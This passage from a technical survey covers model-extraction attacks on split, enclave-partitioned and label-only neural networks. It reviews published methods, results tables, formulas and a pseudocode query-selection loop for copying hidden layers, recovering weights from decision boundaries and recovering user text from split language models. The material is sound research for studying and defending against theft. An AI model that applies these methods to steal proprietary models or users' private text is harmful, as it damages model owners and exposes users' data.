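- Craft-ME starts with random inputs and uses the gradients to change them until the server's loss is low for a chosen label. The replacement then learns from these inputs and labels.
- GAN-ME trains a generator to produce many inputs of this kind.
- GM-ME uses natural images from a related dataset and trains the replacement until its gradients match the server's.
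- SoftTrain-ME uses some of the real training data. It compares the gradients for different labels to estimate how similar the classes look to the server, and trains on these estimates along with the true labels.
- Train-ME uses real training data and labels without any gradients.

Each replacement includes the client's layers, whose weights the attacker already has. The main target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers tested a server that fine-tunes an existing model, so its weights barely change, and one that trains from scratch. The table shows the copy's accuracy by the number of layers on the server:

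| Attack | Fine-tuning, 2 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers | From scratch, 2 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 92% | 83% | 35% | 86% | 36% | 15% |
| GAN-ME | 92% | 85% | 19% | 86% | 40% | 17% |
| GM-ME | 92% | 80% | 12% | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 92% | 90% | 71% | 90% | 87% | 57% |
| Train-ME | 92% | 91% | 70% | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| New model, client's layers not used | 50% | 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

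In the fine-tuning tests, the attacks could use 100,000 gradient queries, and those that needed real training data had 1,000 images. In the tests from scratch, they had 5,000 images. (The paper's text says that attacks without real data reached about 86% against five layers trained from scratch, but its results table shows that figure for two layers.)

Train-ME usually matched or beat the attacks that used gradients. With five layers hidden and 1,000 training images, it reached 91%, compared with 50% for a model trained on the same images without the client's layers. Most of its success therefore came from the layers the client already had, which turn images into features that new final layers can learn to classify from little data. Gradients helped most when the attacker had no real training data.

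Gradients were much less useful when the server trained from scratch, because its weights kept changing. An input with a low loss at one stage could have a high loss later, and gradients from different rounds came from different versions of the server's network. The attackers therefore waited until epoch 160 of 200, when the weights were changing more slowly. Their artificial inputs also interfered with training, lowering the original model's accuracy by two to three percentage points.

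### How much data and how many queries the client needs

With a fixed server, cutting the number of gradient queries from 100,000 to 10,000 reduced the accuracy of the copies with five hidden layers to 77% for Craft-ME, 81% for GAN-ME and 66% for GM-ME. If the server held fewer than four layers, most of the attacks without real data still succeeded with as few as 1,000 queries.

The type of data mattered too. When GM-ME used CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs, against two hidden layers, the rebuilt model agreed with the original on 99.9% of test images. GM-ME worked less well with pictures of digits. Train-ME reached 89% against five hidden layers when its 1,000 images came from only five of the ten classes, 79% with two classes and 47% with one.

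The number of hidden layers is only a rough guide to how hard they are to copy. With five blocks of the classifier MobileNetV2 hidden, GM-ME reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the original's 93.8%. With five layers of VGG-11 hidden and 100 classes instead of ten, GM-ME's accuracy fell to about 1%, no better than random guessing. The attacker may also need to know the exact architecture, because small changes to the replacement's shape made GM-ME fail, although they made little difference to most attacks.

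Moving more layers to the server better protects the server's weights from clients, but it leaves the client with fewer layers, which makes the client's data easier to reconstruct. It also tends to make the client's weights easier to copy, since servers in UnSplit copied shallow clients more accurately than deep ones.

Li and colleagues also tried a defense that penalizes large weights in the client's layers, so that those layers produce less useful features. With five layers hidden, the strongest version reduced Train-ME's accuracy from 90.2% to 76.5%, but also reduced the original model's from 91.7% to 85.0%. A weaker version reduced the original model's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and Train-ME's by only 2.8.

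### Using intercepted features to fool a model

An attacker may want a copy to design adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make the original model give wrong answers. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, consider an attacker who has no access to the weights or architecture of either half, but who submits images and intercepts the activations sent from an edge device to the cloud.

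They suggest two ways this could happen. The attacker might be a customer of a service that exposes its activations. Or the device's half might run in a TEE, with a side channel too slow to leak all the weights but fast enough to leak the activations or the key that encrypts them. They did not implement either attack on hardware.

The activations arrive as a long list of numbers, so the attacker first has to work out their original shape. Because neighboring positions in an image tend to have similar values, comparing how the numbers vary together across many images reveals a pattern that repeats at the width of the original grid. With 512 activations, this method gave the correct width in every case tested.

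The attacker then trains a surrogate, g, which also has an edge half g_e and a cloud half. Extra layers between them reshape the surrogate's activations to match the target's. The training loss is

α‖f_e(x) − g_e(x)‖² + β·(error in the final answer),

where f_e is the target's edge half. The final answer can come from the target's scores or its labels. If the attacker sees neither, the true labels of the images will do.

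Rossolini and colleagues trained surrogates on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 5,000 others. In one test, they used the surrogate to design image changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. These changes fooled the target 96% of the time when the surrogate was trained with intercepted activations, and 61% otherwise. In another test, the attacker could also query the target up to 100 times per image. Even with a surrogate trained only on true labels, adding activations raised the success rate against the classifier ResNet56 from 67% to 96%.

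The activations made little difference to the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary images. They mainly helped it share the target's weaknesses, so a company that tests a stolen copy only for accuracy could underestimate how useful it is for attacks.

The surrogate had to be split at a depth reasonably close to the target's. If the target sent activations from a deep layer and the surrogate was trained to match them at a shallow one, the attack could do worse than without activations. To avoid this, the attacker can train several surrogates on the same intercepted data and choose the most accurate, since more accurate surrogates tended to produce more successful attacks within each test.

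### Split language models leak text more often than weights

Recent attacks on split language models mostly recover the user's text and usually assume the attacker already has the client's layers or something close to them. In Fan and Wang's study, for example, the server uses the client's weights to search for text that would produce the activations it received.

In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much the returned gradients help an attacker. They split GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers, after the sixth layer and gave the attacker the public version of the client's layers. The attacker recovered 94.2% of tokens from activations alone, and 13.7% of 32-token documents without error. With gradients as well, these figures rose to 97.4% and 37.8%. Each gradient carries information about the next token in the text,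 which helped the attacker correct mistakes.

The same experiment shows that an attacker who wants the text would gain little from stealing the client's weights. Using the client's fine-tuned layers instead of the public ones raised token recovery only from 97.4% to 98.3%. The share of documents recovered in full rose more, from 37.8% to 58.6%, because one wrong token makes a document count as a failure.

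Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, use the same similarity between public and fine-tuned weights. In their setup, the client holds the first and last layers, and the server has the original versions of those layers from before fine-tuning. The server passes its output through the original last layers to estimate the private response. It estimates the prompt separately, then refines both estimates by matching the client's activations. Their defense trains the client's last layers to behave differently from the originals, which makes the public weights less useful as a substitute. They tested this defense against text recovery, but not against attempts to rebuild the layers.

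Work on stealing the weights is rarer than work on recovering text. Even in the LLM-Attack Suite by Politis and Pappas, whether a defense passes depends on how much text the strongest attack recovers.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, address theft of the weights instead. Many participants train or run a language model together, each holding a few consecutive layers. A thief could leave and rejoin under new identities until they had collected every part. To prevent this, the system regularly changes the coordinates of the activations between parts. If V is the last matrix of one part and U the first matrix of the next, it picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces

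V with VT and U with T⁻¹U.

The two changes cancel, so the model gives the same answers. But if a thief combines an old V with a newer U, the activations are in the wrong coordinates. In two models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 changes of coordinates barely affected output quality. Changing the coordinates every 30 seconds made inference 3% slower. Using training to repair a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% as many tokens as training a new one.

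Here too, a thief could attack the design without training. The mismatch between two parts is a single unknown matrix, the product of all the changes made in between. If the thief could obtain activations for the same text in both the old and new coordinates, and the model had not otherwise changed, linear regression would recover that matrix. This would take as many independent pairs as the activation has entries, which is 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B. Long and colleagues consider direct attacks impractical and easy to defend against, so the protection depends on both the random matrices and keeping participants from collecting matching activations.

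## Choosing queries to train a replacement

An attacker training a replacement model must query the original for each training example, and some inputs produce much more useful examples than others. Researchers have mostly studied how to choose these inputs for whole image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label or a list of probabilities. Those experiments are related, but they ran in ordinary software and did not test secure hardware.

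### Real task data and public images

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) showed that an attacker with few images like those in the target's training set can still train a replacement by querying the target with pictures of other things. The attacker does not know the target's training data, its architecture or even what its classes mean. They send random images from a public collection, record the probabilities that come back, and train a "knockoff" to reproduce them. Even when the picture is of a chair, the probabilities a bird classifier returns depend on its weights.

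The knockoffs worked well even when their architecture differed from the target's, and the researchers estimated that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30. They also tried an adaptive version, which learns to draw more images from the categories that earn a higher reward. If the reward is the knockoff's loss, the attacker sends more images on which the knockoff still imitates the target badly. This saved queries in some settings. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) applies this method, with a loss-based reward, to whole models.

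The Knockoff attack succeeds partly because of the network the attacker starts from. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attacker as building on large public networks that already recognize many kinds of image, so the queries only have to adapt one of them to the target's task.

### Selecting images from a public pool

*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that they later published as ActiveThief. The target returns only labels, and the attacker has a pool of 100,000 images from ImageNet, a public photo collection. When limited to 30,000 queries, the attacker uses 6,000 random images to check progress and another 3,000 to train a first replacement. In each of ten rounds, the attacker uses the current replacement to choose 2,100 more images, queries the target on them and retrains the replacement from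 scratch.

The researchers compared four selection rules with random choice:

- **Uncertainty** picks the images about which the replacement is least sure, measured by the entropy −Σ p_j log p_j of its probabilities. With three classes, probabilities of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) give an entropy of 1.10, and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give 0.11.
- **K-center** picks the image whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of every image already queried, then repeats. This spreads the queries out.
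- **Adversarial** finds the smallest change to each image that would flip the replacement's label, and picks the images that need the least change. These lie closest to the replacement's decision boundary, the border between two output classes.
- **Adversarial + K-center** first collects many images near the decision boundary, then uses K-center to choose a varied subset.

The attacker runs these calculations on the replacement, so none of them requires a query. The table shows how often the final replacement and the target gave the same label to test images. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

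| Queries | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 images of random noise | 17.6% | 10.6% | 45.5% |
| 30,000 public images, random | 71.6% | 76.8% | 83.8% |
| 30,000, uncertainty | 82.6% | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| 30,000, K-center | 82.9% | 78.3% | 85.9% |
| 30,000, adversarial | 81.2% | 77.0% | 84.0% |
| 30,000, adversarial + K-center | 83.4% | 78.4% | 86.7% |
| All 100,000 public images | 84.2% | 81.6% | 91.4% |

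In older experiments on a network with 12 convolutional layers, replacing noise with real photographs made far more difference than any selection rule. On CIFAR-10, it raised the replacement's agreement with the original from about chance to 77%, and the best rule then added 1.5 percentage points. Selection helped most on Fashion-MNIST, where it added 12 points. With only 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the combined rule did slightly worse than random selection.

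Noise failed because the target put nearly all of it into a few classes. The digit classifier mostly output "6" and the CIFAR-10 classifier mostly output "frog", so the replacement had hardly any examples of the other classes to train on.

Whether the target returned probabilities or only labels also mattered more than the rule for selecting queries. With probabilities, a replacement trained on 10,000 queries agreed with the target 77.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on GTSRB, about the same as one trained on 30,000 queries with labels alone.

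### Points near the decision boundary

An older approach, by Papernot and colleagues, makes new queries out of a few real images. For each image x, the attacker finds how the replacement's score for its label changes with every pixel, and takes a small step of size λ:

x′ = x + λ·sign(∇s(x)),

where s is that score. The target then labels x′, and the attacker retrains and repeats. The purpose is to learn where the target's decision boundaries lie, so that adversarial examples designed on the copy also fool the target. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that copies made this way classify much less accurately than those from other attacks. That is unsurprising, since every new image stays close to one of the few the attacker started with.

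### Generating the inputs

An attacker with no suitable images can train a generator network to make them. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), the generator turns random numbers into images and learns to produce ones for which the target and the replacement give different outputs. The replacement then learns to match the target on those images, and the two steps alternate until the attacker runs out of queries.

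Training the generator requires knowing how the disagreement changes with each pixel, which depends on the target's hidden weights. The attacker estimates these changes by shifting the image slightly in several random directions and querying the target each time. This adds many queries used only to improve the generator.

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) avoids much of this querying by training two replacements and generating inputs on which they disagree. The attacker has both sets of weights, so it can compute the gradients directly. If the two replacements label an image differently, at least one must differ from the target, so the target's label is certain to correct at least one of them.

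Data-free attacks can produce copies nearly as accurate as the target. *CaBaGe* (2024) reports a copy with 75.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 77.52% for the target, when the target returned probabilities. But in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found that these attacks usually need millions of queries, or at least 100 for every image in the target's training set. Attacks with real images mostly used at most one query per training image.

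### Why the results are hard to compare

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by the attacker's data, the form of the target's outputs and whether the attacker used the target's architecture. Of the 24 resulting combinations, the most popular had at most 11 papers and a quarter had none. Comparing attacks from different combinations mostly shows that one attacker knew more than another.

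The papers also measure success differently, and some omit accuracy, agreement or the success of transferred adversarial examples. In tests of adversarial examples, the largest allowed change to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, a difference that can affect the result more than the quality of the copy does. A published query budget may be only the maximum the researchers allowed, even if the copy stopped improving much earlier. 29 papers do not report whether the replacement started from pre-trained weights.

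Nearly all the papers test on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues point to one attack that used noise successfully on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, so success on a simple dataset may not carry over to a more complex one.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that most of the reported success comes from the data the attackers already had, not from what they learned from the target. A useful check is to train the same network on the same data without using the target.

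### The 1% budget for partitioned models

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues gave the attacker a query budget of less than 1% of the size of the training set, or under 500 queries for CIFAR-10, and returned only labels. Li and colleagues later used the same query budget.

The baseline is a "black-box" attacker targeting a model hidden entirely in an enclave. This attacker starts with a public pre-trained model and trains it on the target's labels, using the Knockoff Nets code. Against a partitioned model, the attacker does the same but first copies the exposed weights into the public model. Any difference in accuracy should therefore come from those weights. The researchers measured speed on real SGX hardware but ran the attacks in ordinary software.

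These are the accuracies of the copies when the target was the image classifier ResNet-18:

| Dataset | All hidden (baseline) | Last layer hidden | First four layers hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 87.6% | 93.9% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.4% | 70.1% | 78.0% | 81.6% |
| STL10 (objects) | 21.7% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.5% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 45.4% | 85.7% | 84.7% | 90.8% |

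Hiding the first four layers gave very little protection in Zhang and colleagues' tests, unlike hiding early layers in SOLID. The models differed, but so did the starting weights, which were random in the SOLID tests and came from a public model in Zhang and colleagues' tests. To bring the attack down to the baseline, a designer had to put an average of 82% of the computation in the enclave when hiding layers from the end of the model, and 95% when hiding them from the start.

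The baseline looks weak. In the split learning experiments, a new model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 50% accuracy without any help from the target. A black-box attacker with up to half as many images and a pre-trained network should probably do better than 20%. In the paper's results table, copies of partitioned models are on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as the baseline (the introduction gives 3.8 to 3.9). A stronger baseline would shrink that ratio, but a few hundred labels would still have been enough for a nearly complete copy.

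The 1% limit also favors the defender. On the researchers' desktop computer, an enclave running all of ResNet-18 processed 7.67 images per second. At that rate, 500 queries take about a minute and 30,000 take just over an hour. Five million, a typical data-free budget for CIFAR-10, would take about a week. Public images are easy to get, so the device's owner has little reason to stop at 500 unless the enclave limits the number of calls.

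Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on their own design, TEESlice, using budgets of 50 to 30,000 queries. TEESlice trains and hides only the small private layers it attaches to a public network. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between attacks on TEESlice and attacks on a fully hidden model.

None of these attacks used the activations that cross the boundary, although the device's owner could record them for every image.

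### Realistic and arbitrary activations

An attacker can query the hidden layers by running public images through the exposed early layers, which produces inputs like those the hidden layers receive in normal use. The attacker can also send the hidden layers arbitrary vectors.

Random vectors work very well as queries for a linear layer, because the layer applies the same weights to every input. A deep block can behave differently in different regions of its input space, so its behavior on random vectors may be a poor guide to its behavior on normal inputs.

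Suppose a hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 30), and all 20 entries are about 2 for pictures of wheels. The sum is then about 40 and the neuron returns about 10. If the attacker instead draws every entry from a standard normal distribution, the sum averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and exceeds 30 roughly once in 100 billion tries. The neuron would return zero for all of a million such vectors, so a replacement trained on them would not learn how it responds to wheels. Larger random vectors would switch the neuron on, but they could also push the rest of the block far outside its usual range.

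For a replacement that only has to work on ordinary inputs, real activations are a better starting point than arbitrary vectors. The attacker can add small changes to them, or mix two of them, to cover nearby cases. Arbitrary vectors are useful for methods that solve for weights, such as a critical-point search. Training on noise can also work if the attacker has millions of queries and gets detailed outputs.

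### Measuring which errors matter

If the layers after the segment are exposed, the attacker can find out which mistakes in the replacement affect the final answer. Let h be the shielded segment, ĥ the replacement and g the exposed later layers. Instead of the plain error ‖ĥ(x) − h(x)‖², the attacker can minimize

‖g(ĥ(x)) − g(h(x))‖².

This costs no extra queries, because the attacker has already recorded h(x) and can run g freely.

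For example, let g(y) = 10y₁ + 0.1y₂. An error of 0.1 in y₁ changes the final answer by 1, while an error of 1 in y₂ changes it by 0.1. The plain squared error is 0.01 for the y₁ error and 1 for the y₂ error, so training on it would focus on the error that matters less. The SEM attack on SOLID minimized the plain squared error, which may be one reason its copies failed.

When the segment is at the end of the model, there is no g, and the attacker compares the final answers directly.

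### A selection loop for the boundary

The attacker can combine these ideas by training several replacements and querying the segment where they disagree. *Army of Thieves* (2023) also uses an ensemble to select queries, for whole models. At the boundary, the loop could look like this:

```
pool  ← activations from public images run through the exposed early layers
test  ← random vectors from pool, with the segment's outputs
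train ← other random vectors from pool, with the segment's outputs

repeat:
    fit several replacements to train, each from different starting weights
    error ← average difference from the segment on test, measured after g
    stop if error has levelled off or the query budget is spent

    for each unused vector in pool:
        disagreement ← spread of the replacements' answers, measured after g
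    batch ← vectors with high disagreement, without near-duplicates,
            plus a few random ones
    query the segment on batch and add the pairs to train

return the replacement with the lowest error
```

If three replacements predict 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 for one vector and 1, 5 and 9 for another, the second is the better query because the predictions disagree more. Replacements can agree and still all be wrong, especially if they share an architecture and training data, so each batch includes a few random vectors. Test-set queries also count toward the budget.

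Choosing queries in smaller batches lets the attacker react to each answer sooner, but the extra rounds require more training. When Pal and colleagues split 10,000 queries into 20 rounds instead of 10, agreement on Fashion-MNIST rose from 73.5% to 78.8%, but on CIFAR-10 it stayed at 64.2%.

The classifier experiments are only a rough guide to how many queries this loop would save, because they selected inputs for whole models that returned labels. A boundary pair can contain thousands of output numbers, so a random batch may already provide most of the information needed to train the replacement. If the error levels off while it is still high, the replacement may have the wrong architecture or be stuck in training, and better queries would not fix either problem.

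## Recovering weights when only labels are returned

Since 2024, cryptographers have shown that an attacker can use labels to recover a model's weights, not just to train a replacement. The attacker maps the borders between classes and works out the hidden neurons from the shape of those borders. All the experiments in this section ran in ordinary software on whole networks, and several used information that a real attacker would not have.

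### Finding a decision boundary by bisection

A label carries at most one bit if the model has two classes, and at most about 3.3 bits if it has ten. A small change to the input usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker cannot measure slopes the way attacks on exact outputs do.

An attacker who sees only labels can still measure a single number precisely by using many queries. If two inputs a distance of 1 apart get different labels, the line between them must cross a decision boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps a half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. After n queries, the remaining interval has length 1/2ⁿ, so locating the boundary to one part in a million takes 20 queries, plus two to label the ends. Ten more queries make the result about a thousand times more precise.

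The precision of the input limits how many times its range can be bisected. An 8-bit pixel has only 256 levels, so bisection ends after eight queries, while a 32-bit activation allows about 24.

At a boundary point, the two highest logits are equal. The attacker therefore gets an equation involving the hidden weights without seeing either logit.

### From bends to weights

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover weights from boundary points. A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches, so the boundary between two classes is flat there. The boundary bends where it crosses a neuron's critical points, the inputs at which that neuron switches. Carlini and colleagues call these crossings dual points.

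The two-neuron segment from the section on exact outputs can serve as an example again:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10).

Suppose it now returns only "low" if f is below 12, "medium" from 12 to 15, and "high" above 15. The attacker uses bisection to find two nearby points on the low-medium boundary, such as (0.6, 1.4) and (0.7, 1.3), and follows the straight line through them. This line matches the boundary as far as (1, 1). But at (1.1, 0.9), f is 13.8 and the label is "medium" on both sides of the line, so the boundary must have bent. The attacker uses bisection again and finds the boundary along 7x₁ − 11x₂ = −4. The two straight pieces meet at (1, 1), which is where the first neuron switches.

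The same neuron bends the medium-high boundary at (3, 2). The line through the two dual points is x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0. Its left side is half the neuron's true expression, the same result that exact outputs gave.

If the network has two inputs, a line passes through any two dual points, so the attacker needs a third point to confirm that they belong to the same neuron. With three inputs, a first-layer neuron's critical points form a plane, and the boundary bends along a line in that plane. Two such lines determine the plane. Lines from different neurons almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can test whether two dual points belong to the same neuron by checking whether their lines do. The same test works with thousands of inputs.

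To find the direction of the bend, the attacker measures the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, on each side of the bend. The attacker takes a small step along one input, then bisects along another until the point is back on the boundary. In the example, a step of 0.1 in x₁ requires a step of −0.1 in x₂ on one side of the bend, so the normal is (1, 1). On the other side, a step of 0.11 in x₁ requires a step of 0.07 in x₂, so the normal is (7, −11). For a network with 784 inputs, each normal takes 783 of these searches.

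For deeper layers, the attacker passes the dual points through the layers already recovered, as in peeling, then repeats the test and combines several points for each neuron. Carlini and colleagues needed a few thousand dual points for the early layers and up to millions for later ones.

The attacker still has to find each neuron's sign. Carlini and colleagues walk along the boundary in both directions from a dual point until a neuron in a later layer switches. On the side where the target neuron is on, its changing value also affects later layers, so the next switch tends to come sooner. For the hardest neuron they checked, later neurons changed faster on the correct side at only 59% of dual points, so they took a majority vote over at least 100 dual points per neuron in the first and last hidden layers, and at least 1,000 in the two between.

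The method was tested on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. Most recovered weights were accurate to at least 18 bits, and every sign was correct. Recovering the weights without their signs took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours.

However, this was not a complete extraction from labels. The program computed the boundary's normals from the true weights and assumed all earlier layers were known exactly. The 16 hours also excluded the time needed to group the dual points by neuron, which the researchers estimated would take weeks. The test shows that the main steps work separately, but not that an attacker could carry out the whole sequence.

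### What "polynomial time" assumes

An attack runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Trying every combination of signs takes exponential time. According to Carlini and colleagues, the previous label-only attack did not run in polynomial time and had only worked on networks with up to four hidden neurons.

Their polynomial-time claim assumes that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers and can send any real numbers as inputs. The network must be fully connected, use ReLU and calculate with high precision. The disputed assumption is that each neuron bends the decision boundary somewhere the attacker can find in a reasonable number of queries.

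### Neurons that almost never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, studied neurons that are almost always on, which they call persistent. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU is normally distributed over the attacker's inputs, with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The neuron is then off for about one input in 10²³, so the attacker will never see it switch. Neurons that are almost always off are less of a problem, because the copy can leave them out and still be right on nearly all of those inputs.

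Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on images of digits and clothing and sent them random inputs. They found that the chance of switching for the neuron least likely to switch in each layer fell exponentially with depth. Neurons that rarely switched also produced few dual points.

Missing one persistent neuron also causes errors in the recovery of the next layer. When the researchers left out one neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, the recovered weights had an error that levelled off as they added more dual points. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the target's width.

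Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a neuron that is always on is just a linear function. Suppose a persistent neuron computes p = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ + 10), and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(2p + 5q − 30), where q comes from an ordinary neuron. Because p always equals 3x₁ + x₂ + 10, the second neuron's expression is

6x₁ + 2x₂ + 5q − 10.

The attacker finds where the second neuron switches and so learns the ratio 6:2:5, whose first two terms give the persistent neuron's ratio, 3:1. The copy can then compute p without a ReLU. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the outputs as long as the neurons stay on.

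The researchers tested this on layers with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons and recovered the right combinations almost exactly. Grouping requires comparing three or four dual points at a time instead of two, which takes more computation. They describe both their attack and the original as entirely theoretical, because both assume the attacker can measure dual points without error.

The objection weakens the claim of polynomial time for deep networks, but the exponential growth was observed in experiments with only one way of choosing inputs. A more targeted search might make a neuron that rarely switches do so sooner. The objection also matters less for a shielded segment of two or three layers, provided the attacker can write any vector into the segment's input.

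### Faster grouping and better signs

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) removed the worst delay in the 2024 attack by checking four vectors instead of hundreds. At each dual point, the two boundary normals differ because of the neuron that switches, so the plane they span contains the direction of that neuron's weights. If two dual points belong to the same neuron, their planes share this direction, so the four normals have rank 3 instead of 4.

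A second method estimates the neuron's direction from each dual point separately and groups the estimates that are nearly parallel. It sorted 2,000 dual points in about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the original method.

Chen and colleagues also made the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max-pooling. Because a convolution reuses its weights across the image, they could group dual points from different positions. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, but not its fully connected layers.

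Two papers from September 2026 improve sign recovery by using the normals the attacker has already measured. On the side where a neuron is on, the boundary's normal includes that neuron's weights. In the example above, the neuron's direction is (1, −2). Its cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions line up, is 0.99 with the normal (7, −11) and −0.32 with (1, 1). The first normal is therefore probably from the side where the neuron is on, which is correct.

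*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) makes this comparison over many dual points and corrects for the way earlier layers distort directions. With 50 dual points per neuron, this method got 506 of 510 signs right in a network with five hidden layers. Walking along the boundary got only 337 right from the same points, although Carlini and colleagues had used far more points for most of their neurons.

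Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a similar test in *Normal Alignment* and combined it with a method that solves linear equations for the signs. The combination recovered every sign in two networks. Boundary walking combined with the same kind of equations left errors, even with five times as many dual points per neuron. Fixing these errors by guessing would have taken up to 2⁵² tries for one network and 2⁸² for the other. Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew all earlier layers and the current layer's unsigned weights.

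### Complete extraction from labels

Ito and colleagues then combined the steps to extract trained networks using labels alone. Deeper layers produced false neurons. Some came from later layers, as in the attacks on exact outputs, and the researchers removed them by checking whether the boundary bent where the supposed neuron should switch. Others were flat pieces of the decision boundary that looked like neurons, which they found by comparing each candidate with the normals already measured. To fill in missing weights, they searched for more useful dual points or used cross-layer extraction.

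An earlier complete demonstration, in an updated version of the 2024 paper, used an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues point out that its weights were arranged at right angles to one another rather than trained, which made the signs much easier to find.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for convolutional layers. The methods described above give vectors of weights, with one entry for each input, even when the attacker doesn't know the layer's type. In a fully connected layer, nearly all the entries in a vector are nonzero, while in a 5-by-5 convolution with one input channel, at most 25 are nonzero, and they form a square. The size of the square gives the size of the convolution,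 and the distance between neighboring squares gives its stride (how far it moves at each step). Repeated values reveal the padding and the number of output channels. Points where two positions tie for the maximum reveal the pooling.

The table compares the four 2026 papers. In the network names, "16×4" means four hidden layers of 16 neurons.

| Attack | Target | Queries | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
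| Chen and colleagues | Unsigned weights of 64-64×4-10, third layer | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | 26 of 64 neurons, weight error below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours | Weight error below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chen and colleagues | Unsigned weights of 3072-256×3-64-10, second layer | 7 million, with help from the true weights | 4.2 hours | 238 of 256 neurons |
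| Tang and colleagues | Signs of 192-64×8-10 | 2.3 billion (estimate) | 28 minutes | 512 of 512 signs |
| Tang and colleagues | Signs of 64-96×3-32-10 | 440 million | 39 minutes | 320 of 320 signs |
| Ito and colleagues | All of 784-16×4-10, digits | 5.3 billion | 2 minutes after collecting dual points | 98.5% agreement |
| Ito and colleagues | All of 784-16×4-10, clothing | 5.3 billion | 4 minutes after collecting dual points | 100% agreement |
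| Ito and colleagues | All of 784-16×6-10, digits | 106 billion | 66 minutes after collecting dual points, plus signs | 99.9% agreement |
| Ito and colleagues | All of 784-16×6-10, clothing | 106 billion | 47 minutes after collecting dual points, plus signs | 99.7% agreement |
| Liu and colleagues | Architectures of several convolutional networks | Slightly more than for the weights alone | Slightly longer than for the weights alone | Every tested architecture correct |

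Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 vectors of random noise, not on pictures of digits or clothes. A neuron that rarely switches on for noise might switch on often for real images, and the attack missed a few such neurons in the six-layer networks. The recovered weights are stronger evidence because, with each neuron's weights scaled to length 1, the largest error for any hidden neuron was less than 0.00001.

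The attack used nearly 400,000 queries per weight on the four-layer networks, which have only about 13,500 weights. The 2020 attack, which used exact outputs, needed as few as 24 queries per weight. SEEK, whose attacker sees only labels but can shift inner activations, needs about 46.

Adding two hidden layers increased the number of weights by only 4% but the number of queries twentyfold, because the researchers collected 400,000 dual points instead of 20,000. They chose these amounts in advance, so fewer points might have been enough.

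The largest ordinarily trained networks that anyone has completely extracted from labels have about 14,000 weights and biases. ResNet-18 has about 830 times as many, and Llama-3-8B has about 570,000 times as many. The 935,370-parameter classifier from 2024 is closer in size to ResNet-18, but both teams that attacked it used its true weights for part of the work. It also labels only 52% of its test images correctly, so nobody would deploy it. None of these attacks handles attention or the smooth activation functions in current language models.

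### Labels as a defense for the last layers

An enclave that holds the last layers of a classifier can return only the winning class. How well this protects the weights depends on what those layers contain.

If it is a single linear layer, an attacker who can choose its inputs can still solve for the weights. The boundary between classes 1 and k satisfies

(w₁ − w_k)·x + b₁ − b_k = 0.

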